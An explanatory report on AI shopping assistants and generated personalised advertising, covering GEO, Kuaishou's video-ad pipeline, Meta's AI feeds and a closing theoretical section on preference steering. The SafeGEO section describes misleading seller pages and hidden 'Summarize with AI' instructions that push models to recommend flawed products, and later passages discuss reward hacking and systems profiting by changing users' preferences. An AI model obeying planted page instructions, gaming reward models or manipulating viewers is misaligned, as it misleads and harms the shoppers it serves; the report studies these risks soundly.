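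Since June 2026, customers have also been able to complete a purchase inside some ads on Amazon's Echo Show, a speaker with a screen. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) gives the example of a customer who sees a pizza ad on a Friday night. Within the ad, Alexa uses the favourite toppings it has stored from past conversations to ask if the customer wants a large pepperoni, then places the order.

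In November, Amazon began letting invited customers shop by text message. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*, points out that a text has room for only a few products, so the few the assistant mentions get almost all the attention. Amazon had not said whether ads would appear in these conversations.

Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and in AI Mode, its conversational search. Among shopping searches, the ads are most common for clothing and electronics, according to data gathered for the holiday season and reported in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026).

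Meta's Muse is a general agent that works across many shops, and Constantin reports Meta's claim that shopping is already its main use. Such an agent can compare Amazon's shoes with another retailer's only if both retailers allow it access, and Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026. The owner of a catalogue can therefore limit what a rival's assistant recommends. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, argues that outside agents are still less convenient and that Amazon's own assistant already has a customer's purchase history, address and payment details.

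### Sellers can steer the answer too

Sellers write many of the documents that assistants retrieve. Rewriting pages so that language models will mention or favour a seller's products is called generative engine optimisation (GEO), after the older search engine optimisation. It can be harmless. For example, a product page that clearly states a shoe's weight and cushioning helps both the assistant and the shopper.

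Wen, Zhang and colleagues describe an industry that sells this service. Its companies repeatedly ask live assistants the same questions, track how often a client's brand comes up, and place tailored posts on sites the assistants often cite, such as Reddit. They also cite a Microsoft report on web links labelled "Summarize with AI", which carried hidden instructions to recommend particular companies.

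SafeGEO tests how much damage a misleading page can do. Wen, Liu and colleagues wrote 600 shopping requests, 100 for each of six kinds of product, including office chairs, baby monitors and headphones. They used ChatGPT's shopping research feature to collect real candidate products and web pages for each request. GPT-5.5 split each request into firm requirements and softer preferences and scored the candidates against them. People audited 60 cases. The resulting reference ranking always places products that meet every firm requirement above those that do not.

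For each request, the team picked three products that were not the best match. They promoted one product at a time by rewriting a single page that the seller controlled. The team used 22 kinds of rewrite. Some left out a limitation or claimed a feature the product lacked, some made the seller's page look like independent advice, and others included instructions to the model. The product and all the other pages stayed the same. As a control, the team also wrote an accurate page in the same format.

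The table shows how often the promoted product reached the model's top three, averaged over the eight most realistic kinds of rewrite. The last column shows the rate with the most effective defence, which required the model to list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking.

| Model | Accurate page | Misleading page | Misleading page with evidence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 49.9% |
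| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 39.1% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 90.9% | 73.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, did only slightly better, with a rise from 4.6% to 72.6%. The best product usually stayed in the top three alongside the flawed one, but the flawed one often ranked first. With Gemma, the top recommendation broke a firm requirement in 75.6% of cases, up from 16.9%.

Even when Gemma's answer identified the product's flaw, the product still reached the top three in 58.6% of the analysed cases, compared with 92.8% when it did not. Asking the models to give reasons and cite sources was an unreliable defence and lowered the overall quality of all three models' rankings, so reasons alone don't make a recommendation trustworthy. Telling the models to ignore instructions hidden in pages helped little, since many of the strongest rewrites distorted the evidence and contained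 no instructions.

These rates probably overstate what an ordinary seller could achieve, because the test always included the misleading page among the documents the model read. A real seller would first have to get the page retrieved. The test used single requests, whereas deployed assistants can ask follow-up questions and draw on memory. It also did not cover the models behind ChatGPT or Alexa.

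### What shoppers gain

The strongest argument for these systems is that people can describe a problem before they know which product would solve it. For example, a shopper can say that their knees hurt after ten miles, which no shop offers as a filter. They can also redirect the assistant in plain language, for instance by ruling out anything over $100. Comparison is the other main benefit that companies advertise. Amazon says its assistant can compare selected products by features, price and reviews, and show up to a year of price history, which would help shoppers spot false discounts. OpenAI argues that ads can also be more useful in a conversation, because people often use ChatGPT while weighing options.

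Most of the published measurements concern sales. Amazon reported that customers who used Rufus while shopping were at least 60% more likely to buy, and Jassy said that American users of Rufus's successor spend 50% more per order than other customers. People who ask an assistant detailed questions may already be closer to buying or be shopping for more expensive things, so neither figure shows whether the assistants increased sales, or whether they helped shoppers or steered them.

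SafeGEO's results on web pages that had not been rewritten come closer to measuring the benefit to the shopper. The three models in the table included a best-matching product in their top three for 52% to 71% of requests, but their first choice broke at least one firm requirement in 23% to 39% of cases.

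## How can a platform make an advertisement or video to fit a viewer?

A shopping assistant can write a different sales pitch for each person, but the photographs and videos shown with it usually still come from the seller. Video is slow and expensive to produce, so a seller makes few versions. A shoe company might film three advertisements, and the recommender shows each viewer whichever one looks most likely to work.

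Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *NextAds*, a proposal for generated video advertising, write this as a choice from a finished pool. Let *U(v | u, p, c)* be the advertising value of showing video *v* to user *u* for product *p* in context *c*. The ordinary system picks from the pool 𝒫, and a system that can make videos searches the much larger space 𝒱 of everything it could produce:

$$v = \arg\max_{v \in \mathcal{P}} U(v \mid u, p, c) \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad v = \arg\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} U(v \mid u, p, c)$$

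If 𝒱 includes everything in the pool, the best video in 𝒱 is worth at least as much to the advertiser as the best one in the pool. In practice, the system also has to find the best video in 𝒱, make it in time and keep the cost below the extra revenue.

Kuaishou, a platform with more than 400 million daily users, runs a system of this kind for advertisements. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it from the first prediction to the finished video. The paper's example viewer is a woman aged 25 to 34 who is interested in life as a young mother, baby care, household essentials and good value. Suppose the advertiser sells nappies.

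### From predicted interests to a script

Kuaishou's earlier model, OneRec, used a single semantic ID for each video. The new system splits it into a content ID, which represents what is in the video, such as its objects and topics, and a creative ID, which represents its style, rhythm and atmosphere. A funny nappy advertisement and a tender one could share a content ID but have different creative IDs.

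To compute these IDs for an existing video, the system first uses a captioning model to write one description of the content and another of the style. A second model combines the video with each description to produce a content vector and a style vector. Training penalises overlap between the two, to keep style information out of the content vector. Residual quantisation then turns each vector into its own series of codes. The collision rate, which measures how often different videos receive the same ID, is 2.6%, compared with 18.2% under an earlier Kuaishou method.

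The recommender takes the young mother's age, gender, region, device type and past behaviour as input. In about a tenth of a second, it predicts the content and creative codes of a video she is likely to respond to. The codes might describe a parent at home late in the evening, filmed in a warm, unhurried style.

A system like OneRec would look for an existing video with those codes. Kuaishou's new system can instead pass them to an instruction model, a language model with 8 billion parameters that writes a shot-by-shot script. The script specifies scenes, camera movements, pacing and visual style. For advertisements, the model also receives product information and marketing topics. A script for the young mother might open on a parent reaching for the last nappy at midnight, cut to the price of a bulk pack, and end with the pack on the doorstep.

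To train the instruction model, Kuaishou had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write scripts for existing videos, then trained the model to reproduce each script from the video's IDs. A version four times as large matched the reference texts slightly better (a similarity of 0.82 instead of 0.81), but the team kept the smaller one because it costs less to run.

### Three agents make the video

The script goes to three agents. All of them are the same language model, with 32 billion parameters, working under different instructions and with different tools:

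- The visual agent plans the storyboard, including the layout and timing of each scene. Its tools include Kuaishou's own models for generating video from text or from a still image.
- The audio agent adds speech and music that fit the scene changes.
- The effects agent adds subtitles, transitions, visual effects and a call to action, such as a prompt to buy.

Each agent works from the plans of the agents before it. The system then checks whether the pictures, sound and effects fit together, and it can revise them up to twice.

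Cheng and colleagues compared the agents' videos with those from a conventional pipeline that runs the same kinds of steps in a fixed order. Three AI judges preferred the agents' videos in 70.1% of comparisons and the conventional ones in 28.7%. People preferred the agents' videos by a smaller margin, 52.9% to 34.4%. The 20 people in this study included engineers, product managers and advertising clients, so their preferences show how the videos look to people who build or buy advertising and are weak evidence of how much viewers would like them.

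The AI judges use the team's scoring guide to give an advertisement points for an opening that uses suspense or a "pain-point" (running out of nappies at midnight, for example) and for a clear, urgent call to action.

### What the reward measures

Kuaishou trains the system on three scores. The first, user feedback, covers clicks, likes, saves and purchases. The second, interest alignment, measures how closely the script and finished video match the predicted IDs. The third, video quality, combines the look of the video with how well the sound and effects fit the pictures.

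Real feedback arrives too slowly to use alone. *AgenticGen* (2026), a separate project on advertising video, explains that each video has to run long enough to produce a stable result. Even then, chance and biases in the advertising system can hide the video's own effect. Kuaishou therefore adds predictions from its ranking models to the real responses.

The formula makes feedback the main goal and treats the other two scores as constraints:

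$$R(y) = R_{\text{feedback}}(y) - \lambda_a \max\big(0,\ \tau_a - R_{\text{align}}(y)\big) - \lambda_q \max\big(0,\ \tau_q - R_{\text{quality}}(y)\big)$$

Here *y* is a candidate output, τₐ and τ_q are the minimum scores for alignment and quality, and λₐ and λ_q set how heavily the system penalises a shortfall. An output that reaches both minimums keeps its whole feedback score, and exceeding them does not raise the score.

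For example, suppose the minimums are 0.80 for alignment and 0.70 for quality, and both penalty weights are 2.

| Video | Feedback | Alignment | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.50 |

Video C gets the most clicks or sales, but it doesn't rank first because it is too far from the viewer's predicted interests. Video A matches those interests best and has the highest quality, but training favours video B, which gets more clicks or sales than A and barely meets the minimums for interest match and quality.

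The penalty weights change during training. A control rule, of the kind that holds an oven at a set temperature, adjusts them according to how far outputs fall short. The team sets each minimum by reference to the scores of the model before reward training:

$$\tau = \mu + k\sigma$$

where μ is the average score, σ the standard deviation and *k* the strictness. For the three agents, *k* is 1.1 on both constraints. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about one in seven of the earlier model's videos would have passed each test. The instruction model and the recommender have looser limits on alignment (0.8 and 0.3) and none on quality. Training then scores each candidate relative to its group, as in GRPO.

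None of the three scores measures whether the viewer is better off. A purchase counts the same even if the buyer regrets it a week later. Interest alignment compares the video with the system's prediction, which the viewer never sees or confirms. Quality covers how the video looks and sounds, but the formula has no term for whether the video's claims about the nappies are true.

The predicted part of the feedback score can also lead to reward hacking, as happened with JD.com's generator. Kuaishou's generator has many more ways to exploit a ranking model's errors because it can change the script, pictures and sound, while JD.com's could only choose among existing products. The two constraints rule out videos that look bad or don't match the viewer's predicted interests, but not ones that are attractive, on topic and misleading.

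### Videos for people with the same predicted IDs

The instruction model takes about 2.5 seconds and the agents about 180, so the young mother would have scrolled on long before her video was ready. The platform also could not feasibly make a video for everybody. Kuaishou's app averaged 417 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026), a Chinese business news report. A pipeline that makes one video at a time finishes about 480 a day, so giving each daily user one new video would take about 870,000 pipelines running around the clock.

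Kuaishou instead makes videos "nearline", meaning in the background, and stores each one under its IDs. When the recommender predicts the young mother's IDs, one of three things happens:

- If the store has a video with both the content ID and the creative ID, she gets it at once.
- If it has the content ID but not the creative one, she gets a video about the right things in another style. The system schedules the missing version and makes the most frequently requested styles first.
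- If it has no video with the content ID, she gets the one with the nearest IDs, and the missing video joins the queue with priority.

She may therefore never see the video that her behaviour prompted. It goes to the next viewer with the same predicted IDs, who could be her on another day or a stranger with similar habits. "Personalised" here means fitted to a set of predicted interests that many people can share. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many people are typically shown the same video or how many videos the store holds.

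The company adds videos to its catalogue to meet predicted demand. A viewer's request still returns an existing video, but the system commissioned that video because the recommender kept predicting an interest that nothing in the catalogue matched. An ordinary recommender can influence what creators make only indirectly, by giving some videos more views.

Kuaishou has since described a similar commercial product. According to 第一财经, the company said in its third-quarter results that its AI advertising tools now use signals of user interest and can generate new material when the existing library does not cover an interest well enough. The report describes the new material as better suited to the target group, which also suggests that each video is made for a group of viewers rather than for one person.

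Average daily spending on AI-generated short-video advertising on Kuaishou was 20% higher than a year earlier, according to 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026), an article on the same results. That figure covers all such advertising, personalised or not. The article also reports that Kuaishou plans capital spending of 26 billion yuan in 2026, up from about 11 billion in 2025. Most of the 2026 spending is for computing power for its video generator Kling and other large models.

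### What the live advertising test found

Cheng and colleagues tested three versions on Kuaishou's advertising platform and measured revenue. They compared each version with the company's older recommender, which scores existing videos. They also compared the two newest versions with a generative recommender that chooses from existing videos.

| Version | Revenue against the older system | Revenue against the generative baseline |
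|---|---|---|
| Generative baseline | +3.526% | – |
| With separate content and creative IDs | +4.460% | +0.902% |
| Full system, with generated videos | +5.462% | +1.870% |

Personalised video generation and the training that goes with it can account for only about one percentage point of the 1.870% revenue gain, although the team attributes all of it to generation. The team's own table shows that the new IDs alone raised revenue by 0.902% while the system still chose from existing videos. Moving from that version to the full system raised revenue from 104.460 to 105.462, a gain of 0.96%, on a scale where the older system is 100.

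Even that point of gain may not come entirely from generation, because the full system also adds training on the three scores. This training changes the recommender as well as the models that make the videos, so better predictions could account for part of the gain.

第一财经 puts Kuaishou's online marketing revenue at 17.9 billion yuan for the quarter, so a gain of roughly one percent would be worth about 170 million yuan every three months if it held across all of that revenue. It is harder to judge whether the gain is real, because the paper gives no confidence intervals and does not report how long the test ran or how many users took part. Yi and colleagues' interval for HERO, Alibaba's system, extended about 2.7 points either side of the estimate. With that much uncertainty, an effect of one point would be indistinguishable from zero. Kuaishou's test may have been far more precise, but readers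 cannot check. *DIRECTOR* (2026), another paper on a Kuaishou recommender, does give each version's share of traffic (10%) and the length of the test (seven days).

The paper also doesn't report what share of the advertisements were generated, which matters most for judging how strongly generated advertisements influence people. If 5% of the advertisements shown were generated, and they caused the entire 0.96% gain, revenue from those placements rose by about 19%, which would suggest a powerful new form of persuasion. If half were generated, it rose by about 2%, which would suggest a modest improvement.

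The test also did not include generated videos that ignored the viewer's interests, so the gain could come from fitting videos to people or from giving advertisers more and fresher videos. As in other A/B tests of recommenders, some of the gain could also come from better prediction without any steering.

### How finely other companies personalise

In *HLLM-Creator*, Chen, Ran and colleagues (2025) describe a ByteDance system that writes titles for search advertisements on Douyin, the company's Chinese video app. They say writing a separate title for every pairing of user and advertisement is impractical, so the system sorts users into 256 groups by their past clicks. For each advertisement, it writes titles for the few groups that match best. A full update takes about five hours.

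Some titles name the group, as in "a must-have for office workers". Others change which features come first. For people who seem to care about quality of life, the system might mention that a product is healthy and smart and leave out that it is cheap. In a live test against a version that already had AI-written titles, the personalised titles raised ByteDance's main advertiser measure by 0.476%. But a quarter of the model's titles failed an offline check for invented information, and the company runs a further filter before any title goes live.

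JD.com has tried the same approach with pictures. In *One Size, Many Fits*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide each product's audience into at most five groups and generate a background image for each. The groups depend on the product. For smartphones, men and women click on different images, while for shoes the larger difference is between younger and older people. One group might see running shoes in a natural landscape, and another might see the same shoes on a sports field. The team trained the generator on click rates within each group and tested it live for a week on 10,000 products. Clicks rose from 1.46% of views with the untrained version to 1.54% with the trained one. A competing method that aims for the highest overall click rate, without groups, reached 1.51%.

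Another JD.com project, *Design Your Ad* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), does aim at individuals. It uses one person's click history to generate both the image and the text of an advertisement. A person might have clicked on a bookshelf because its text included "baby grade" and on a lipstick because of its pink background, so the model has to work out which past clicks matter for the new product and whether the words or the picture prompted them. The team scored the generated advertisements by how closely they resembled ones the person had clicked on. It did not test them on live users, so the scores show that the model can imitate a person's past choices but not that it can influence future ones.

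Alibaba has also let software design the product itself. *Sell It Before You Make It* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a merchant types a description of a garment, chooses among generated photographs of it on a digital model, and puts it on sale. Production starts only after enough orders have come in. Click and purchase rates were more than 13% higher than for items designed by people. However, the system learns the merchant's taste and every shopper sees the same garment, so the result does not show how fitting an item to each shopper would affect those rates.

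| System | What it makes | For whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Lin and colleagues) | Images of clothes not yet made | The merchant | Deployed |
| JD.com (Lu and colleagues) | Advertising images | Up to five groups per product | One-week live test |
| ByteDance (Chen and colleagues) | Advertising titles | 256 groups | Deployed |
| Kuaishou (Cheng and colleagues) | Advertising videos | People with the same predicted IDs | Deployed |
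| JD.com (Xu and colleagues, *Design Your Ad*) | Advertising images and text | One person | Offline prototype |
| *NextAds* (Xu and colleagues) | Advertising videos | One person | Concept and small tests |

### Advertisements for one person

*NextAds* describes a system companies might build if video became cheap and fast enough to produce. Like Kuaishou's system, it divides the work among agents. One plans the advertisement, one produces it, one checks it, and a fourth turns the checks and viewers' reactions into instructions for the next version. The main difference is that it keeps a memory for each person, which records their interests, the styles they like, their unstated needs and how they make decisions, for instance whether they are sensitive to price.

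With this memory, the system can plan a series of advertisements. In one demonstration, for an espresso machine, the first video shows a familiar weekday problem, rushing out and queuing for coffee. Later videos show a cosy routine of making coffee at home and then a weekend brunch, and the last gives the product details and a stronger push to buy. If the viewer swipes away early, the next video starts faster. *MAPS* (2026), a separate design for video advertising, also revises its advertisements from one showing to the next. Kuaishou's stored videos do not form a story for one viewer, although feedback on them shapes later videos.

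The system can also place an advertisement inside a video that someone is already watching. In a clip about spicy hotpot, it finds a suitable moment to move from the heat of the food to a refreshing drink, then returns to the meal.

The team tested both forms with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the planner and Sora 2 as the video generator. Each test used 50 people's viewing or reading histories and five products per person, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the results from 0 to 10. For stand-alone advertisements, the score for matching a person's preferred style rose from 1.8 for generic versions to 7.1, and the products remained about as recognisable and accurate. Advertisements inside other videos blended in much better than generic ones, scoring 8.7 instead of 3.9, but accuracy about the product fell from 9.6 to 7.9, and variety among one person's advertisements dropped from 9.6 to 2.8. No real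 viewers took part, so these scores show only that another model judged the videos to match the histories.

Personalization sometimes spoiled the advertisement. An Adidas video for someone interested in Nike could contain shapes resembling Nike's logo. The system also put an industrial-looking razor in a soft pastel room. The team suggests using a less personalized version when the viewer's interests have little to do with the product.

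In the *NextAds* design, the checking agent also reviews each video before it goes out, looking for deceptive techniques, unfair stereotypes, use of sensitive personal information and unlicensed material. It then adds a label saying that AI made the video. The experiments did not measure how well these checks work. Kuaishou's paper does not describe a similar check, although the company may review advertisements separately.

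Xu and colleagues propose three ways to limit the cost and delay. A platform could predict likely pairs of users and products and make their videos in advance, much as Kuaishou does for shared interests. It could show a ready-made opening and generate the rest while the person watches, using their reactions so far. Or it could make a new video only when the expected extra revenue exceeds the cost of generating it. Under the last rule, individual videos would go first to the people whose choices are worth the most to advertisers and seem easiest to change.

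## What happened when companies launched feeds of AI-generated video?

Advertisers pay for Kuaishou's generated videos. In September 2025, two American companies tried generated video as entertainment, in feeds made up entirely of AI clips. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, added a feed called Vibes to its Meta AI app, and OpenAI released an app named Sora, after its video model. OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026. Meta kept Vibes running after that, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, soon talked to investors more about other products than about Vibes.

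### Vibes and Sora

Both products worked much like TikTok, except that users could make videos without a camera. A Vibes user types a description, such as "a cat baking bread in a tiny kitchen", or changes a clip that someone else has made. The model generates the video, the user posts it, and Meta's recommender determines who sees it. The recommender may rank the video higher for someone who watches a lot of baking, but thousands of people might see the same video because it isn't tailored to each viewer.

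Vibes is therefore an open catalogue with a ranking system on top. The generator fills the catalogue faster and more cheaply than filming would.

On the Sora app, too, users wrote the prompts and OpenAI ranked the results, though users could also tell the recommender in plain language what they wanted to see. People could put their own faces into clips, and their friends' faces with permission. Such a clip may be meant for only a handful of viewers, but the user who made it chose those viewers.

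Dorn (2025) asked in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* whether the TikTok model can work "when nearly everyone involved is a bot". The performers were synthetic, but the ideas still came largely from people typing prompts.

Bill Peebles, who led Sora at OpenAI, said the app passed a million downloads in under five days, while it was still invitation-only. This shows strong early interest, but downloads don't measure how many people were still watching a month later. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg told investors that retention for Vibes was "looking good so far" and that usage was growing quickly from week to week, but he gave no number for either.

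Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, added on the same call that the amount of media people generated in the Meta AI app had risen more than tenfold since Vibes launched. That increase is hard to judge without the starting level, and it measures how much people make, while a feed depends on people watching. Three months later, Li reported in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) that the number of people generating media in Meta AI each day had tripled in a year. The two figures cover different periods, but they would fit a pattern in which a fairly small group makes many clips.

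OpenAI said it closed Sora to focus its work as demand for computing power grew. It said the research team would continue to work on simulating the physical world, with robotics in mind. A company may close even a popular app if it can use the same chips more profitably, so the closure is better evidence about cost than about whether people liked the videos.

### What Meta told investors

Zuckerberg has described a future of AI-made content on several earnings calls, and the wording has changed in an important way.

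In October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg divided the history of social media into two eras. In the first, people saw posts from friends, family and accounts they followed. In the second, platforms added videos from creators whom viewers did not follow. He said AI would now add "yet another huge corpus of content" because it made creating and remixing easier. In this account, people still make the content, and he argued that recommenders become more valuable when there is more to sort through.

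By January 2026, his description had changed. He said Meta's apps felt like algorithms that recommend content, but users would soon open them and find an AI that understood them and could show them good content "or even generate great personalized content for you". In that version, the company's software decides what to make for each viewer.

The July version is harder to interpret. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said that two new models, Muse Image and Muse Video, would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to what friends and creators already supply. He also said people can "discover" this content, which suggests that it would exist before the viewer arrived. "Personalized" could mean made for the viewer, or made by millions of users for their own purposes and then matched to viewers by ranking.

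All three statements were about the future. The improvements Meta could quantify on the same calls came mostly from choosing better among existing items. In July, for example, Li introduced the Meta Generative Recommender, which uses language models to predict the best advertisement for each person instead of scoring every possible one. Like Netflix's GenRec, it only selects existing items.

Meta already uses AI to alter ordinary videos. In January, Li said that hundreds of millions of people a day were watching videos that AI had dubbed into another language, and that this was increasing time spent on Instagram. Dubbing adapts only the language of a video to its audience, and the content still comes from the original creator.

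Advertisers are the other large group of users. Li put the revenue passing through Meta's video-generation tools at an annual rate of $10 billion in late 2025, and by July 2026 more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making advertisements. These tools start from the advertiser's material, whereas Kuaishou's system starts from a viewer's predicted interests. That difference may be shrinking, because Meta has introduced a tool that uses data on how past advertisements performed to help advertisers decide what to make next. Viewers' reactions therefore now influence production as well as ranking.

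### Muse Image and Muse Video

Meta released Muse Image on 7 July 2026 and showed samples from Muse Video the same day. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) describes the video model as "coming soon" to creators and to the Meta AI app. Muse Video ranked third for text-to-video on Arena, a site where people compare the outputs of rival models, although Meta acknowledged weaknesses in fast motion and in matching sound to picture. One sample was an advertisement in the style of a customer's home video, made from a prompt that asked for a cluttered kitchen and a generated woman enthusing about her kettle.

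Three weeks later, when Zuckerberg spoke of a nearly infinite universe, he listed Muse Image among the models Meta had shipped that month, but not Muse Video. *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now*, from Tom's Guide, reports that AI dance clips are coming to Instagram Stories and explains how to make them, so the user starts the process there too.

Muse Image also makes images only on request, but Meta has made requests very easy. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) describes more than 30 new effects for Instagram Stories and a panel of ready-made prompts, where one tap restores an old photograph or turns the user into a clay figure. Meta's research announcement also lists "personalized presets" in Instagram among the model's uses. If Meta chooses which presets each person sees, it helps decide what to make, even though the person still has to tap.

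Another Muse Image feature comes closer to personalised generation. A user can photograph a room and ask Meta AI to redesign it with real products from the web or from Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for buying and selling goods. In Meta's demonstration, the model searches listings around San Francisco for vintage furniture, picks six items by style and budget, and produces a picture of them in the user's bedroom. The user asks for the picture and can name a style, but the software chooses which goods appear.

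At launch, Meta let people generate images by tagging a public Instagram account as a reference. The company removed the option within days, on 10 July, after complaints, and said it had "missed the mark".

The table sets out who does what in each product.

| Product | Who prompts | Who ranks | Made for a particular viewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibes | Users | Meta | No, unless a user makes a clip for someone |
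| Sora app (closed April 2026) | Users | OpenAI | No, unless a user makes a clip for someone |
| Muse Image | Users, sometimes with a preset | Nobody, until a user posts the image | Yes, for the person who asks |
| Muse Video (as announced in July 2026) | Creators and Meta AI users | Nobody, until a user posts the video | Only at a user's request |
| Meta's advertising tools | Advertisers | Meta | No, they make variations for a campaign |

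### Late 2026

By October 2026, Meta was talking mainly about its personal agent, Muse. Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of the October call, says that about a quarter of them use Muse on any given day and that its retention is more than twice that of Threads, Meta's text-based network, at the same stage.

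Zuckerberg's opening remarks in that translation mention neither Vibes nor Muse Video. Because the translation is cut, this is weak evidence by itself, but he also didn't mention Vibes in his full prepared remarks in January and July. Executives tend to repeat good numbers, as Zuckerberg did with Muse. Vibes had probably not become a major product by then, though it may have kept a loyal audience that was too small to interest investors.

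Meanwhile, ranking kept improving. Li told investors in October that better matching of videos to viewers had raised watch time on Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, by more than 4%. Facebook had also finished rolling out generative retrieval of existing videos in its main feed and Reels worldwide.

Meta has also extended the Vibes model to games. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*, reported in July that people describe a small game or interactive toy in Meta's Pocket app, AI writes the code, and others can find the result in a social feed. The games respond to touch and can use the phone's camera and photographs, so one game could look different to each player. Pocket came from the team behind an earlier app, Gizmo, whom Meta hired in March. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US*,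 Gizmo shut down on the day Pocket became available across the US.

### AI clips in ordinary feeds

People also see AI-generated video outside dedicated apps. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened a new TikTok account and classified the first 500 videos on its main feed. It counted 294 of them (59%) as "AI slop", according to Constantin (2026) in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. The proportion on YouTube was about a third of that.

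News reports often wrongly apply the 59% figure to a separate, much larger sample of 10,742 videos, which Kapwing drew from 20 popular categories. Children's content had the highest rate of any category in that sample, at 57%, so the overall rate cannot have been 59%.

Kapwing's definition covers videos with obvious AI-generated visuals and low-quality compilations whose scripts and voices clearly come from AI, so some of the 294 may contain ordinary footage with a synthetic narrator. But the count misses any AI-generated clip that passes as filmed. The result also comes from only one account, and another might have seen a different mix. Kapwing, whose customers make videos for these same feeds, has a commercial interest in the publicity that a striking figure brings.

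Even if the count is accurate, it describes what TikTok shows a new account. The account had no history, so TikTok can't have fitted those 294 clips to its holder's interests. The count shows that filling a catalogue has become cheap and that TikTok's default ranking does little to keep such clips out, but not that new users wanted them.

### Demand, cost and steering

People clearly enjoy making AI videos and images, at least for a while. There is much less evidence that they want a feed containing nothing else. One of the two big launches closed within eight months, and Meta gave no audience figure for the other on its calls. AI clips seem to spread better when they are mixed with other content, as on TikTok, although TikTok shows them to people who did not ask for them.

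Cost helps explain why these companies let users write the prompts and then show each clip to many people. Meta took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had 3.64 billion daily users, or about 19 cents per user per day. Suppose someone watches 100 ten-second clips a day, about 17 minutes of video. If Meta made every clip for that person alone, it would have to spend less than 0.2 cents on each to avoid using up all the revenue from an average user. If 1,000 people watched each clip, Meta could spend up to $1.93 on it. American users are worth more, several hundred dollars a year according to Zuckerberg, but even at a dollar a day the limit for a clip made for one person would be one cent.

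Falling prices could change this. Zuckerberg expects the Muse agent to use computing power ten times more efficiently within a year. A similar improvement in video generation would make videos for small audiences affordable well before videos for individual viewers. Advertisers can also afford higher costs, because a single sale may pay for many videos.

These launches provide little evidence about whether generating content can steer what people want, mainly because Vibes and Sora still worked like TikTok in the relevant way. A person decided what to make, and a recommender determined who would see it. If either feed changed what people wanted, it did so by ranking videos from a larger and stranger catalogue.

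The published figures also don't measure whether generated content changes what people want. Downloads, clips made and return visits only show whether a product attracts people. Someone can spend an hour on Vibes and still want the same things afterward, while a single picture of a redesigned bedroom might sell them a lamp they had never considered. To measure this effect, Meta would have to show some users the redesigned room and others an ordinary listing for the same lamp, then compare what each group bought and whether they were still happy with it a month later.

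## Why might producing content steer people more strongly than ranking it?

The argument that producing content steers people more strongly than ranking it is mostly theoretical. It compares two systems with the same reward, users and information about those users, but one can only rank existing items, while the other can also make new ones.

A system that produces content has more options than one that ranks existing items. As in the *NextAds* formula, the extra options can't make its best available result worse, provided it can find the best item. This comparison applies to steering only if the result includes the reward from the user's later visits.

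A company can also shape more of the content by training a generator than by training a ranker. The reward can affect the opening line, the presenter's face, the pace of the cuts and the claim about cushioning.

Finally, a ranking system can only show content that already exists. If nobody has made a video for nervous first-time marathon runners who have just looked at a $170 pair of shoes, it can't show one.

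If the reward closely follows what people want, a system that produces content has more ways to please them than one that only ranks it. Steering becomes a concern only if the system can get more reward by changing people than by serving them as they are.

### When changing the viewer pays

Suppose a video app shows the shopper one running video per visit. Item A is a plain shoe review that earns a reward of 1 each time. Item B is a warning that ordinary shoes are slowly ruining runners' knees. The shopper finds it unpleasant, so it earns only 0.5, but afterwards they worry about their knees and watch more, and every later visit earns 1.5.

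Over *H* visits, A earns *H* in total. B earns 0.5 + 1.5(*H* − 1), or 1.5*H* − 1.

| Visits | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 |

B wins over any horizon longer than two visits, even if the worry fades after two further visits. If the visits continue indefinitely and the company discounts each successive visit by a factor γ, as Pinterest's reward does for later actions, B wins whenever γ is above 0.5.

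A ranking system can use B only if someone has made it. Otherwise, the most the system can get over ten visits is 10, while a generator could get 14. If B is already in the catalogue, the two systems tie. The generator's advantage therefore depends on how often items like B are missing.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who dislikes them at first. The first showing gives the system a reward of −100 but changes Bob's outlook, so each later one gives a reward of 100. If the system maximizes the sum of these rewards, each based on Bob's preferences at the time, its best strategy is to convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. The paper also proves a general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences who cannot return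 to the first after switching to the second. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, then changing the person is the optimal policy over any sufficiently long horizon.

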